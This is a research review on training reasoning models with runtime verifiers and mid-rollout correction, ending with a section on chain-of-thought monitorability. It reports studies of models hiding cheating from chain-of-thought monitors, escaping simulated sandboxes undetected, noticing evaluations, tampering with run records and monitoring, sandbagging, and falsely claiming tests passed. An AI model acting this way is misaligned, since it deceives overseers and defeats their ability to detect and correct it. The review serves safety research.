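*Stepwise Think-Critique* (Xu, Lan and colleagues, 2025) trains a single model to both reason and check its reasoning. After each paragraph of reasoning, the model writes a short critique and marks the paragraph 1 for correct or 0 for incorrect. A paragraph marked 0 stays in the context, and the model continues from there with the critique in view.

The model first learns the format from about 5,000 solutions with critiques by GPT-5. Reinforcement learning then rewards right answers, correct formatting, and a final critique that correctly judges whether the answer is right. The reward for critiques affects only the critique tokens, so the model can't earn it by changing its reasoning. The reference answer is used only to calculate rewards, so no text in the rollout can leak it.

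This training raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average on five mathematics benchmarks from 41.2% to 48.4%. The same model scored 48.5% with a prompt that switched the critiques off, so writing critiques didn't improve accuracy at answer time, and the gain may have come largely from ordinary reinforcement learning on answers. The critiques also caught only 57% of wrong steps, and about half of the steps they marked as wrong were sound, according to GPT-5-mini, which supplied the labels. That many false alarms could have done serious harm in a system with rollbacks.

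### Learning from text the model did not write

GRPO is designed for training a model on text that the model itself generated. It compares each token's probability under the updated model with its probability under the version that generated the rollout, and stops rewarding an increase beyond a set limit, typically about 20%. If an inserted word had a probability of 0.001, one round of training can raise it to only about 0.0012. Very unlikely words also produce large and erratic updates.

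One solution is to keep the inserted text in the context without training the model to produce it. *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) does this with short notes that the system adds after a rollback, and it uses artificial training examples to teach the model how to continue after them. This suits a model that will also have a verifier when it is in use. A model that works without one benefits less because it won't receive the notes.

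Chen, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *MInTRL*, do train on the inserted text. Theirs is the closest of these methods to a runtime verifier for written reasoning. On mathematics, the model writes up to 512 tokens, and a judge looks for the earliest wrong step. The system deletes everything from that step on, the judge writes at most 64 tokens in its place, and the model resumes. This can happen up to four times per rollout. Training then fits the following relation as closely as it can:

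β log(new probability / old probability) = reward − mean reward of uninterrupted rollouts

The probabilities in the formula are for the whole rollout, and β controls how far the model can move in one update. The formula can be applied to text the model didn't write. The main version replaces the old log-probability of inserted tokens with a fixed value, because the true value can be extremely low. On a problem where every uninterrupted rollout fails, a corrected success has a target of 1 and the failures have a target of 0. Training therefore makes the success more likely without making the sound steps in the failures less likely.

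Qwen3-1.7B averaged 35.5% on three mathematics competitions with this method, compared with 17.7% for GRPO. Another model, trained on the judge's complete solutions before GRPO, reached 25.2%. With Qwen3-4B, the method's lead over GRPO shrank to 3 points. Results were best when the judge wrote about 2 to 4% of the tokens. With too many insertions, the model did worse than one trained with none.

A stronger corrector isn't always better. RTI worked best when the 9-billion-parameter model corrected itself, and worse when a 397-billion-parameter model corrected it. The larger model's corrections were probably better, but they were also less like what the smaller model would write.

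In *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026), the model being trained writes all the text itself. A teacher lists the errors in a finished solution, and the model rewrites the solution from the last error onward with that list in its prompt. Training then uses the rewrite with the list removed from the prompt. Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was 54.7%, compared with 50.1% for ordinary distillation, in which the model learns to match the teacher's predictions on text the model wrote. When the model received only the correct answer instead of the list of errors, accuracy fell below that of ordinary distillation, probably because the model learned to state answers without deriving them.

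The same work includes a rare comparison with help given during the rollout. A method in which the teacher takes over part of the generation scored about one point lower. So for mathematics, correcting during the rollout may have no advantage in training, because no user is waiting for the answer and a critic that reads the finished solution has more information.

### Does the model come to need the verifier?

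A model that always practises with help may learn to rely on it. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares two hints for a model stuck on an equation. The first, "Try factoring the left-hand side", suggests an approach the model could have found itself. The second gives the factors, (x − 2)(x − 3), so the model doesn't have to find them, and training on the resulting success may only teach it to use such hints.

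*Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) tests this directly. A model that always had worked solutions in its prompt during training did slightly better when it had correct ones at test time. Without them, it did worse than a model helped only after failing alone. In *Placing Puzzle Pieces Where They Matter* (2026), gradually withdrawing hints during training gave an average of 62.6, compared with 60.8 for fixed hints. *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives hints only on problems where every reward in a group is the same, much as RTI acts only after a group fails.

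These hints come before the model starts, but the evidence from mid-rollout correction is also fairly reassuring. Models trained with ProCeedRL, RTI and MInTRL were tested without a verifier, and they mostly scored higher than models that never had one. During RTI training, the success rate before any correction rose above GRPO's. With MInTRL, the gap between corrected and uncorrected rollouts shrank towards zero, and the method switches the judge off after an initial phase of training.

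Training still doesn't give the models the verifier's full benefit. On unfamiliar household tasks, an untrained Qwen3-8B rose from 47.1% to 69.2% when it acted as its own critic during the task. Without the critic, it reached 55.2% after ProCeedRL training and 59.0% after training to imitate the successful corrected rollouts. Training thus captured between a third and just over half of the gain, so a developer who is able to keep the critic running may want to do so. None of these results shows what happens to a model that trains with a verifier from start to finish and then loses it.

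### Does the model learn to please the verifier?

The other risk is that a model learns to write reasoning that passes the check but is no sounder. ProCeedRL, RTI and MInTRL limit this risk by rewarding only the final outcome. But the verifier still influences what the model learns, because it determines which steps stay in the corrected rollouts. If a critic tends to miss errors in confident prose, for example, more of those errors will survive. An algebra checker ignores anything it can't parse, so a model could avoid interruptions by writing its calculations in words.

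After MInTRL training, "wait", "actually" and "maybe" were 55 to 84 percentage points more common in the opening of answers to programming tasks than after GRPO. Accuracy also rose, so the change wasn't purely stylistic, but the word counts don't measure how much of the extra doubt led to a correction.

The pressure is greater when the verifier's approval is part of the reward. *MiRL* (Tian, Khan and colleagues, 2026) starts rollouts just before a point where an agent previously made a typical mistake, such as claiming that tests had passed without running them. The agent earns a reward only if it completes the task and a judge that reads its next five steps finds that it avoided the mistake. The judge returns only yes or no, so the agent has no text to imitate.

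On new examples, the trained agent repeated these mistakes 43 to 57% less often, according to two language-model judges. The judges could have missed mistakes that the agent had learned to disguise. But including the judge's verdict in the reward also raised the score on a separate set of terminal tasks by 6.5 points, which disguising mistakes would not do by itself.

Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) were the first to demonstrate the danger clearly, in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. They trained a reasoning model on programming tasks in which it could cheat, such as by making tests pass without solving the problem. A second model, the monitor, read the chain of thought and often caught the cheating because the reasoning model wrote down its plan. The researchers then added a training penalty for reasoning that the monitor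 flagged. Under strong pressure from this penalty, the model kept cheating but stopped mentioning it in its reasoning, so the monitor no longer caught it.

Later work suggests the problem is wider. *Reasoning Under Pressure* (2025) found that rewarding a model for misleading a monitor made the monitor less accurate, but rewarding it for being easy to monitor did not reliably help. *Chain-of-thought obfuscation learned from output supervision can generalise to unseen tasks* (2026) reports that a model can learn to hide its reasoning even when only what it does after reasoning is penalised, and that this can spread to other tasks. A monitor that reports almost no misconduct may therefore have stopped working, as *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (2026) warns.

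Mid-rollout correction has had no comparable test. The experiments on ProCeedRL, RTI and MInTRL measured task success and did not look for misconduct that the verifier missed. Xu and colleagues did check for reward hacking, and report that their model still marked a realistic share of steps as wrong. This rules out a critic that approves everything, but the reasoning could still have adapted to what the critic misses. A proper test would train a model under a runtime verifier on tasks where cheating increases the reward, then count how often it cheats, using a program that examines only the model's actions.

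## Testing whether an interruption repairs errors or only changes the style

After MInTRL training, models expressed more doubt, but the word counts did not show whether the doubt led to any corrections. Similarly, when a verifier interrupts a model at run time, accuracy may rise because the model repaired the error or because of something else about the interruption.

### Four explanations for a gain

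Suppose a verifier interrupts a model after a false equation, and the model then reaches a right answer it would otherwise have missed. The model may have recomputed the equation and carried the new result through, as intended. But the interruption also made the model reason for longer, and any pause might have had the same effect. The message may have revealed the answer, or enough of it to guess the rest. Or the word "Wait" in the message may have changed the tone of the text. Models tend to continue in the style of what comes before, so after a hesitant sentence a model may write more cautiously and catch errors that the verifier never flagged.

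The cause of the gain matters to developers. If any pause works, they can insert "Wait" from time to time instead of using a verifier. If the interrupting message leaks the answer, the gain will disappear on problems whose answer nobody knows in advance.

The table shows what each explanation predicts. A false message has the same form as a true one but marks a sound step as wrong.

| Explanation | Bare "Wait" at the same point | False message | True message | Further prediction |
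| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The model repaired the error | Little gain | No gain, or a loss | Gain | The faulty step changes, and later steps use the new result |
| The model reasoned for longer | Gain | Gain | About the same gain | The gain disappears if the model has to answer at once |
| The message leaked the answer | No gain | No gain | Gain | The gain remains if the model has to answer at once |
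| The text became more cautious | Gain | Gain | About the same gain | A doubtful phrase elsewhere in the reasoning works as well |

Several explanations can be true at once. If a bare "Wait" adds three points and a true message adds ten, the message's content accounts for about seven of those ten.

### Flagged and unflagged answers

The algebra checker raised accuracy by 1.4 to 5.6 points overall. To find out where the gain came from, Elimelech and colleagues also ran the checker on the finished answers from the uninterrupted runs and noted which ones it would have flagged. They could then compare the interrupted and uninterrupted runs separately for flagged and unflagged answers.

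| Model | Share of answers flagged | Gain on flagged answers | Gain on unflagged answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B | 21–22% | 6.0 points | About zero |
| Gemma-4-12B | 41–42% | 6.4 points | About zero |
| Qwen3-30B | 53–55% | 10.2 points | About zero |

Comparing groups that researchers pick out afterwards is fairly safe here, though it is often misleading. The checker changes nothing before its first flag, so the two sets of runs differ only by chance up to that point, and whatever made the flagged answers more accurate must have happened after it. If the two sets of runs had differed in some other way, such as their settings, the unflagged answers would probably have changed too.

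Elimelech and colleagues compared models with and without the checker, but didn't test a bare "Wait" or a message about a correct equation. Their result therefore doesn't distinguish the effect of repairing errors from that of a pause or a change of tone, since all three occur only where the checker flags an error.

The messages could also sometimes leak answers, because they give the value of each side of the equation. These values are usually intermediate results, but the model may write the integral it has to solve on the left and a wrong result on the right. If the program can evaluate the integral, its message then contains the correct answer to six decimal places, which is generally precise enough for the benchmark's grading program. Leaving the values out of the messages would show whether this matters.

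Elimelech and colleagues also report that 21 to 51% of the flagged wrong answers, depending on the model, became correct when the checker intervened. This is not a direct measure of repair, because many wrong answers become correct on a second attempt anyway. Even without the checker, Qwen3-30B often got the same problem right on some attempts and wrong on others.

A rough calculation suggests that much of this movement cancels out. The checker found a false equation in up to 72% of a model's wrong answers. If that figure and the 51% are both for Qwen3-30B, as its high share of flagged answers suggests, the rescued answers make up 0.376 × 0.72 × 0.51, or about 14%, of all its answers. Its accuracy rose by only 5.6 points, so at least 8% of its answers must have gone from right to wrong between the two sets of runs. Much of the movement in both directions is probably ordinary variation. The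 five uninterrupted attempts at each problem could be used to correct for this, because they show how often a model that gives a flagged wrong answer gets the same problem right on another attempt without help.

### Replaying the message

Bhat and colleagues used a replay experiment to test the effect of each message before the model reasons any further. They took saved Qwen3-30B runs in which interwhen had sent at least one message while the model worked on mazes and spatial maps. For each message, they prepared two versions of the text, one with the message and one without it. They ended both versions with the opening of an answer box and measured the probability the model gave to the correct one of four letters.

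On mazes, the first message raised this probability from 0.40 to 0.88, on average over 281 runs. Longer reasoning can't explain the jump, because the model had to answer at once. A more cautious tone is also an unlikely cause, because general doubt should move the probabilities towards 0.25 for each letter, not towards the correct one. Bhat and colleagues didn't include a version with a neutral sentence in place of the message, which would have tested this directly.

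The remaining explanation is the information in the message, which may have narrowed down the answer without leading to any repair. The questions ask about details such as the number of right turns, and the message can say that the model's count of turns is wrong. In an invented example, the model gives a probability of 0.40 to the correct letter, 0.55 to one wrong letter, and 0.05 to the other two together. If the message rules out the favoured wrong letter, the correct letter's share rises to 0.40/0.45, or 0.89. Elimination alone could therefore produce almost exactly the rise that Bhat and colleagues found, even if the model retraced none of its moves. The published averages don't show how the model divided its probability in individual runs.

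On spatial maps, messages raised the probability of the correct letter by 7.9 points on average, compared with 32.6 on mazes. Map messages report that a claim contradicts the description, and that claim often isn't one of the four options. We would expect this smaller rise if maze messages work partly by ruling out options.

The map results also provide some evidence of repair. With interwhen running, final accuracy on maps rose by 10 points, measured over all questions, including those where the verifier sent no message. The immediate effect of a message is too small to explain this gain unless most runs received several messages, so the reasoning after the message probably contributed much of it.

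Later messages had much less effect than the first. The second to fifth maze messages raised the probability of the correct letter by about 8 points on average, weighted by the number of runs that received each message. Bhat and colleagues explain that the model already gave the correct letter a high probability by then, so it had less room to rise.

### Resuming failed rollouts with a critique

Maniparambil and colleagues compared two kinds of interruption. They collected 55 failed rollouts by Olmo-3-32B-Think, an open-weight reasoning model, on 39 hard mathematics problems. The model had failed all eight attempts at 19 of those problems. They gave the model the correct solution in its prompt and had it critique each failed rollout. They then cut each rollout at the first sentence the critique objected to, inserted "Wait, I should correct this reasoning." and the objection, and had the model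 continue eight times. In the control condition, they inserted only the "Wait" sentence.

| Problems | "Wait" sentence only | "Wait" sentence and critique |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 19 that the model had never solved | 4.3% | 9.3% |
| All 39 | 10.9% | 13.4% |

The difference is statistically significant on the 19 unsolved problems but not on all 39. The significant result is based on a small number of right answers. If the unsolved problems had as many failed rollouts each as the others, the model gave about 20 right answers in some 215 attempts with the critique and about 9 without it.

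If each problem counts equally in the averages, the two rows also imply that accuracy on the other 20 problems was about 17% in both conditions. So the critique helped only on problems that the model had seemed unable to solve. The algebra checker, by contrast, mostly helped Qwen3-30B on problems it could already sometimes solve. A critique that helps with otherwise unsolved problems probably gives the model information it lacked, which the critic could have taken from the solution.

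The critiques also rarely located the error. On problems of this difficulty, the model's own critiques quoted a passage within five sentences of a confirmed error in only 21% of rollouts. Either the critiques in those rollouts produced most of the gain, or some critiques helped without finding the error, by giving the model facts from the solution.

Another weakness is that the control condition cut every rollout at a fixed depth instead of where the critique objected. If the critique's cuts tended to come earlier, they removed more of the faulty reasoning, which may account for part of the gain. Inserting the "Wait" sentence at the critique's cut point would have controlled for this.

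Maniparambil and colleagues could also have easily added a false message when they resumed the failed rollouts, but they didn't. They had used critiques of rollouts on other problems as a placebo when measuring how critiques change a model's predictions. The omission matters because critiques can help regardless of what they contain. Maniparambil and colleagues cite an experiment by Stechly, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023) on graph colouring, a standard reasoning problem, in which prompting a model repeatedly helped equally whatever the content of the critiques.

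### How style affects accuracy

Rewording a model's reasoning can affect accuracy even when the content stays the same. Von Recum and colleagues had another language model paraphrase the beginning of sound chains of thought, then let the original model continue. The share of sentences expressing doubt was about 15% in ordinary reasoning but about 7% in the paraphrased text, and it stayed at about 8% in what the model wrote next. The models still solved most of the problems, but accuracy fell more consistently than after any of the other six edits, which included wrong steps and invented facts. Several models also finished early, with chains of thought about 60% shorter.

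The cautious-text explanation describes a real effect, though the experiment may overstate it. The paraphrase replaced all the reasoning up to the cut, while the other edits changed only the latest step. The paraphrasing model could also have dropped useful details, but Von Recum and colleagues checked 100 paraphrases by hand against the originals for changes in meaning.

Adding doubt may not help as much as removing it hurts. In another experiment, on 326 logic problems, von Recum and colleagues added "Wait" directly after each edit. They counted a problem as solved if most of eight continuations were right. The ranges in the table cover five positions in the chain of thought, and each figure is an average over nine models.

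| Text just before "Wait" | Change in problems solved, in percentage points |
| --- | --- |
| A correct step written by another model | 0.0 to 0.6 |
| A wrong step | 0.6 to 0.9 |
| An invented fact | 0.4 to 1.1 |
| Paraphrased reasoning | 0.2 to 3.0 |
| The start of reasoning about an unrelated topic | 6.6 to 20.5 |

"Wait" helped most when the model only had to notice that it had drifted off the problem. It made almost no difference after a wrong step, but the models already recovered from nearly all wrong steps without it, so it had little room to help. The experiment used only chains of thought that had originally led to right answers. On problems where a model makes its own mistakes, a bare "Wait" might help more because more runs need correcting, or less because the model doesn't recognise the mistake.

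Reasoning models can often find an error once they look for it. Von Recum and colleagues also gave models faulty solutions and asked for the first wrong step. On multi-step arithmetic, the reasoning model QwQ-32B found it 90% of the time, compared with 44% for the older GPT-4. On word sorting, QwQ-32B found it only 53% of the time. A pause might therefore correct many of the calculation errors that a checker's message would, so it is especially important to compare the algebra checker with a control that inserts only the word "Wait".

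Words of doubt don't show that a model has repaired an error. In one example, a model responded to a correct step from another model with "Wait, actually, that's correct" and carried on. Expressions of doubt became more common after every kind of edit except paraphrasing, then returned to their normal rate within about five sentences. They were only slightly more common in runs that ended with a right answer.

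Recovery depended far more on which model continued the reasoning than on which model had started it. When QwQ-32B took over disrupted reasoning from a 1.5-billion-parameter model, it solved 97% of the problems. The smaller model solved 67% when it took over from QwQ-32B and 65% when it continued from its own text.

### Whether the corrected step affects the answer

A repair can raise accuracy only if the faulty step would have changed the answer. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, measured how often that happens. They took correct solutions and altered one step in each, either a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through. They then deleted everything after that step and had the model continue. Some alterations changed a number or an operation, while others asserted a wrong answer or reversed a conclusion. The table shows how often the continuation ended in a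 wrong answer.

| Model | Grade-school mathematics | Multiple-choice knowledge questions | Harder reasoning tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 5.1% | 2.7% | 16.8% |

For Gemma, the difficulty of the task mattered much more than the kind of change. Changing numbers led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on the grade-school problems and 64.5% on a set of hard arithmetic expressions. The size of the change hardly mattered. Errors near the start led to wrong answers in 33.5% of cases, compared with 22.5% for errors near the end.

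If Gemma reaches the right answer despite 96% of the errors in grade-school problems, correcting those errors can fix at most about four answers in a hundred. A large gain from a verifier on such problems would need an explanation other than error repair. Repair has much more room to help on hard tasks.

These percentages may not apply directly to a runtime verifier. Jia and Mu inserted errors into problems that the model had solved, whereas a model's own error is more likely to reflect a misunderstanding that it can't correct. For the DeepSeek model, the only one of the three trained as a reasoning model, the altered steps were in the solution it writes out after its main reasoning, so it may already have known the answer. The automatic scoring was also wrong about some answers to the harder tasks. When people checked a random sample of Gemma's continuations, they found that errors led to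 a wrong answer in 24% of cases on those tasks, compared with 44% according to the automatic labels. The order of difficulty stayed the same, with 15% on the knowledge questions and none on grade-school mathematics.

Translation is a less artificial test, because the errors are the model's own. In *Should We be Pedantic About Reasoning Errors in Machine Translation?*, Bao and Carpuat (2026) used GPT-5.2 to look for mistakes in the reasoning that two 8-billion-parameter models wrote before translating from English into seven languages. GPT-5.2 found at least one mistake in 73% of Qwen3-8B's attempts and 80% of Ministral-3-8B's. In one case, Qwen3-8B mistranslated a chick's "down" as *plumilla*, a pen nib, in its reasoning and then used that word in its Spanish translation.

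Bao and Carpuat then edited the reasoning. The mildest edit only hedged the wrong claim, others deleted it or had the model reason again, and the strongest supplied an "oracle" correction. Small edits had little effect on translation quality. Stronger ones resolved more of the errors but had mixed effects on quality. Changing only the tone of a claim therefore seems to do little here, and even a correct repair doesn't guarantee a better translation.

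Checks by bilingual annotators suggest some reasons. Only half of the errors flagged in Spanish were genuine, so many of the corrections there were unnecessary. In Urdu, 93% were genuine, but only about 41% of the errors showed up in the translation, and fixing the others could hardly improve it. The annotators found none of the 30 Urdu translations they checked acceptable, so the model may also have been too weak in Urdu to use the corrections.

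### Judging a repair by its wording

Surface features of the text after an interruption can easily distort judgements about whether the model repaired the error. Jia and Mu wanted to separate runs in which the model openly corrected the altered step from runs in which it silently ignored it. Their first rule counted words such as "wait" and "actually" as signs of correction. It failed on the knowledge questions because some of the inserted errors contained those words. On grade-school mathematics, it missed cases where models reached the right answer by a shortcut without comment. The rule gave a silent-bypassing rate of 41% there, while a language-model judge gave 94.5%.

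The faulty labels also made a detector look far more accurate than it was. A probe trained on them predicted the model's behaviour with 99.9% accuracy, but the same kind of probe on the same activations reached 75.0% with the judge's labels. Jia and Mu attribute the difference to the faulty labels, which depended partly on the kind of error inserted and so let the probe score well by recognising the edit.

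The judge classified between 4% and 89% of the runs that didn't follow the error as silent bypassing, depending on which of four prompts it received. Two people working independently agreed on 97.4% of cases, and they often labeled a run as silent bypassing when the production judge had labeled it as a correction. The judge's prompt had no effect on whether the final answer was right.

A test of a runtime verifier should mainly measure whether final answers are correct. Where a program can check the steps, it can also confirm that the replacement for a flagged step is correct. Using a critic for this is riskier, because some critics flag steps for their style and might count a run as repaired when it only sounds more confident.

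### A test with four conditions

The experiments so far each lack at least one of the comparisons needed to separate the explanations. A fuller test would run the model under the verifier until the first flag, carry out the rollback, and save the text at that point. The researchers would then continue from the same saved text in four ways:

1. No interruption. The model continues with nothing added.
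2. A bare "Wait".
3. A false message, which has the same wording and length as a true one but names a step that passed its check.
4. The true message.

Every condition includes the rollback, so none benefits from discarding more text than the others. Starting from flagged runs also avoids diluting the effect. If the verifier flags only 22% of runs, as the algebra checker did with Qwen3-4B, a six-point gain on those runs is little more than one point across all runs.

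The test should include two uninterrupted runs. The first is the baseline, and the second shows how many answers change without any interruption. The table gives invented results for 400 problems. The first uninterrupted run solves 200 of them, and changes are counted from that run.

| Condition (hypothetical) | Right answers | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No interruption, second run | 200 (50%) | 40 | 40 |
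| Bare "Wait" | 212 (53%) | 48 | 36 |
| False message | 188 (47%) | 36 | 48 |
| True message | 240 (60%) | 72 | 32 |

72 wrong answers became correct with the true message, but 40 became correct in the second uninterrupted run, so reporting only the 72 would greatly exaggerate the message's effect. Compared with that run, the message rescued 32 more answers and spoiled 8 fewer, a net gain of 40 correct answers.

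The 3-point gain from "Wait" could easily be luck. With 400 problems per condition and accuracy near 50%, the standard error of the difference between two separate groups is

√(0.5 × 0.5/400 + 0.5 × 0.5/400) ≈ 0.035

or 3.5 percentage points. The 95% margin is about twice that, so the gain is 3 points plus or minus 7. The 10-point gain from the true message is clearly outside the margin. Its 7-point lead over "Wait" is only just outside, and the false message's 3-point loss is well inside.

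Pairing, or using the same problems in every condition, makes the comparison more precise because only the answers that change contribute to the margin of error. For "Wait", 84 answers changed, with a net gain of 12, or 3 points. The margin of error is about 4.5 points, which is smaller than the 7 points without pairing but still larger than the gain. Reducing it to 3 points would take about 900 problems with pairing, or about 2,100 per condition without it. A good chance of detecting a real 3-point effect would require more problems than that.

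The four conditions still don't separate repair from a leaked answer, since both predict that only the true message will help. The replay method can separate them. At each interruption, the researchers copy the run and make the copy answer at once. Suppose the copies are right 40% of the time after "Wait" and 41% after the true message. Then the message revealed almost nothing about the answer, and its 7-point advantage must have come from the reasoning that followed. If the figures are 40% and 47%, the message alone could account for the whole advantage. Open-ended questions suit this test better than multiple choice, because a message can't help by eliminating options.

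One more condition is needed only if the bare "Wait" helps. It tests whether the benefit comes from longer reasoning or a more cautious tone by inserting the doubtful phrase at a random earlier point and limiting the model to the length it wrote without an interruption.

It also helps to send the false message in runs that the verifier did not flag, to measure how often a false alarm derails sound reasoning. A designer needs to know this before setting the threshold for interrupting.

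## What written reasoning does not show a verifier

Most of the verifiers described so far look for mistakes. A runtime verifier could also look for misconduct, such as an agent faking a test result or escaping its restricted environment. The verifier would then have to stop the agent before the agent acts, because a corrective message afterward can't undo the harm.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well an observer can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. A verifier that relies on the chain of thought also needs the model to write down its intention, in readable form, before it acts.

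Suppose an agent has to repair a function and one of the tests expects the value 42. If the agent writes "I could just return 42" and then issues the edit, the verifier can hold the edit back. If it writes only "Updating the function now", the verifier can judge only the edit itself. An admission after the edit would help an investigator, but by then the verifier can no longer hold the edit back.

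### Reasoning that a model has to write down

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass each token through a fixed number of layers. This limits how many consecutive reasoning steps a model can carry out before it writes the next token. To go further, it has to write down an intermediate result and build on it. Korbak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, argue that long chains of reasoning must therefore pass through the text. They also expect the most severe harms, such as a sophisticated cyberattack, to require planning that depends on such chains.

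The argument doesn't cover misconduct that needs little planning, and models can do increasing amounts of reasoning silently. AISI measures this with mathematics problems that a model must answer without written working. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for the models AISI had tested before was about 6 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings. Both times are estimates of difficulty. In an earlier assessment of Astra, AISI warned that its estimate might be too high if similar problems had been in the training data.

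Hard-coding a test result or deleting a log probably takes far less reasoning than a 40-minute competition problem, so a capable model may not need to write anything about it. If it still does, the verifier is relying on the model's tendency to write out its reasoning rather than on an architectural limit that forces it to. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) reports that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models, a change OpenAI says was not intentional.

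The evidence is better for problems beyond the silent limit. OpenAI gave Astra mathematical side tasks to solve without alerting a monitor. A monitor that read both the reasoning and the actions, and was looking for irrelevant mathematics, detected them every time. OpenAI concludes that Astra probably can't hide complex reasoning inside ordinary text. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on the model's system card (the safety document published with it), objects that this test was easy because the monitor was already looking for the right thing. It also points out that written notes can help a model misbehave without containing anything incriminating, because a task may need a long chain of thought even though the part that would reveal the misconduct needs none.

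### OpenAI's two proxies

In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026), Wang, Low, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI studied which parts of a model's development make it harder to monitor. They used two indirect measures: how well the model performs without a chain of thought, and its controllability, or how well it can shape its chain of thought on request.

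Silent reasoning improved with some changes to the architecture and with lower perplexity in the base model, meaning it predicted ordinary text better before further training. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase controllability.

The link with perplexity is awkward because pretraining aims to make models predict text well. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence for this link and asks developers to publish the relationship for their own models. If the link holds, developers can't avoid the problem just by keeping training rewards away from the chain of thought.

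Wang, Low and colleagues call both measures imperfect. A model that could solve a problem silently may still write out every step, and a model that can follow an instruction about its reasoning may never conceal anything unprompted. A runtime verifier needs the intention to appear before the action, and neither measure shows whether it does. Wang, Low and colleagues still conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

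Architecture is the most disputed explanation for Astra's decline in monitorability. A technique called recurrent depth runs the text through some of the same layers more than once, so the model can do more computation before it writes the next token. According to *Astra is hard to monitor*, OpenAI says that Astra uses a small amount of recurrent depth and that this did not cause the decline. The commentary questions whether greater capability alone explains such a large drop.

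### Control over the chain of thought

Eight months earlier, the evidence on controllability had been reassuring. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, published in March 2026, reported tests of thirteen reasoning models on a set of more than 13,000 tasks. Each task combined a benchmark problem with one instruction about the reasoning, such as to write only in lowercase or to avoid certain words. The models complied between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. They often wrote in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction, but kept breaking it.

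If a model can't avoid using a particular word in its reasoning, it probably can't keep a plan out of it either. Models also had less control over their reasoning as it got longer, and telling them they were being monitored increased that control only slightly. OpenAI presented the test as an early warning because nobody knew why control was so low or whether it would stay low.

It didn't stay that way. For chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, the Astra system card gives these success rates:

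| Model | Chains of thought successfully controlled |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

The March figures are not limited to chains of this length, so they aren't directly comparable, but the rise from one OpenAI model to the next is steep. The March result may not have held for every developer even at the time. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, released before the test existed, has more control over its reasoning than any current model.

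OpenAI's two studies also found different effects of reinforcement learning on controllability. In March, OpenAI found that it reduced one open-weight model's controllability by more than a factor of ten, but by November it had found that reinforcement learning can also increase controllability. The open-weight model was trained only on mathematics, so the effect may depend on the training tasks. Following an instruction about format is also much easier than concealing a plan while carrying it out, and none of these scores measures how often a model would try to conceal one.

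### AISI's tests before release

AISI tests models from several developers before release. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2 December 2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues conclude that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

In one test, AISI told models to leave specified content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones but still struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. This is encouraging for long tasks, where the model has more chances to reveal something to a verifier. AISI gives no figure for how often models leave things out without being told to.

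Another test measured what a monitor misses if it sees only the actions. Models tried to escape a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what an agent can reach. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. For a newer model, which AISI identifies only by the code name DERWENT, the rate was 32%. The monitor detected nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions.

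The 45% excludes runs in which the model refused to try, and Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of its runs overall. If it refused equally often in the weakest sandbox, it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs there. AISI also used a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off. The monitor did not read the reasoning, so we cannot tell from this result whether the chain of thought would have revealed the attempts. But checking actions alone, the obvious fallback if written reasoning becomes uninformative, has become less reliable in at least one setting.

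Models also increasingly take the observer into account. In 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote that evaluators were reading its chain of thought. A monitor can easily find such remarks, but they weaken the test, because a model that behaves well when it suspects a test may behave differently in use. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor was present.

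### Using the window while it lasts

Korbak and colleagues nevertheless argue for using written reasoning while it remains informative. It can reveal a plan before any harmful action, in language that a person or another model can read. *Monitoring monitorability*, an OpenAI paper from December 2025, found that reading the chain of thought detected more misbehaviour than watching actions alone, and that most models at the time were fairly but not perfectly monitorable. Taylor, writing in a personal capacity in May 2026, judged that monitors could usually catch models that deliberately did something bad.

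OpenAI's agents have recently tried to alter records of their own runs and to weaken the monitoring of internal workloads. According to 凤凰网科技, their reasoning remained transparent in these cases, and the independent evaluator METR found no evidence that they had successfully tampered with it. A monitor that read the reasoning could therefore have seen what they were doing. But these are only the incidents that someone noticed, so they don't show how many others left no trace.

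Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that "our ability to rely on CoT [chain-of-thought] monitoring is progressively diminishing". OpenAI's Astra system card describes monitoring as an additional layer of protection and calls the model's own alignment the main safeguard, for which "there is no substitute". It also says that OpenAI probably could not reliably catch Astra covertly underperforming on a test.

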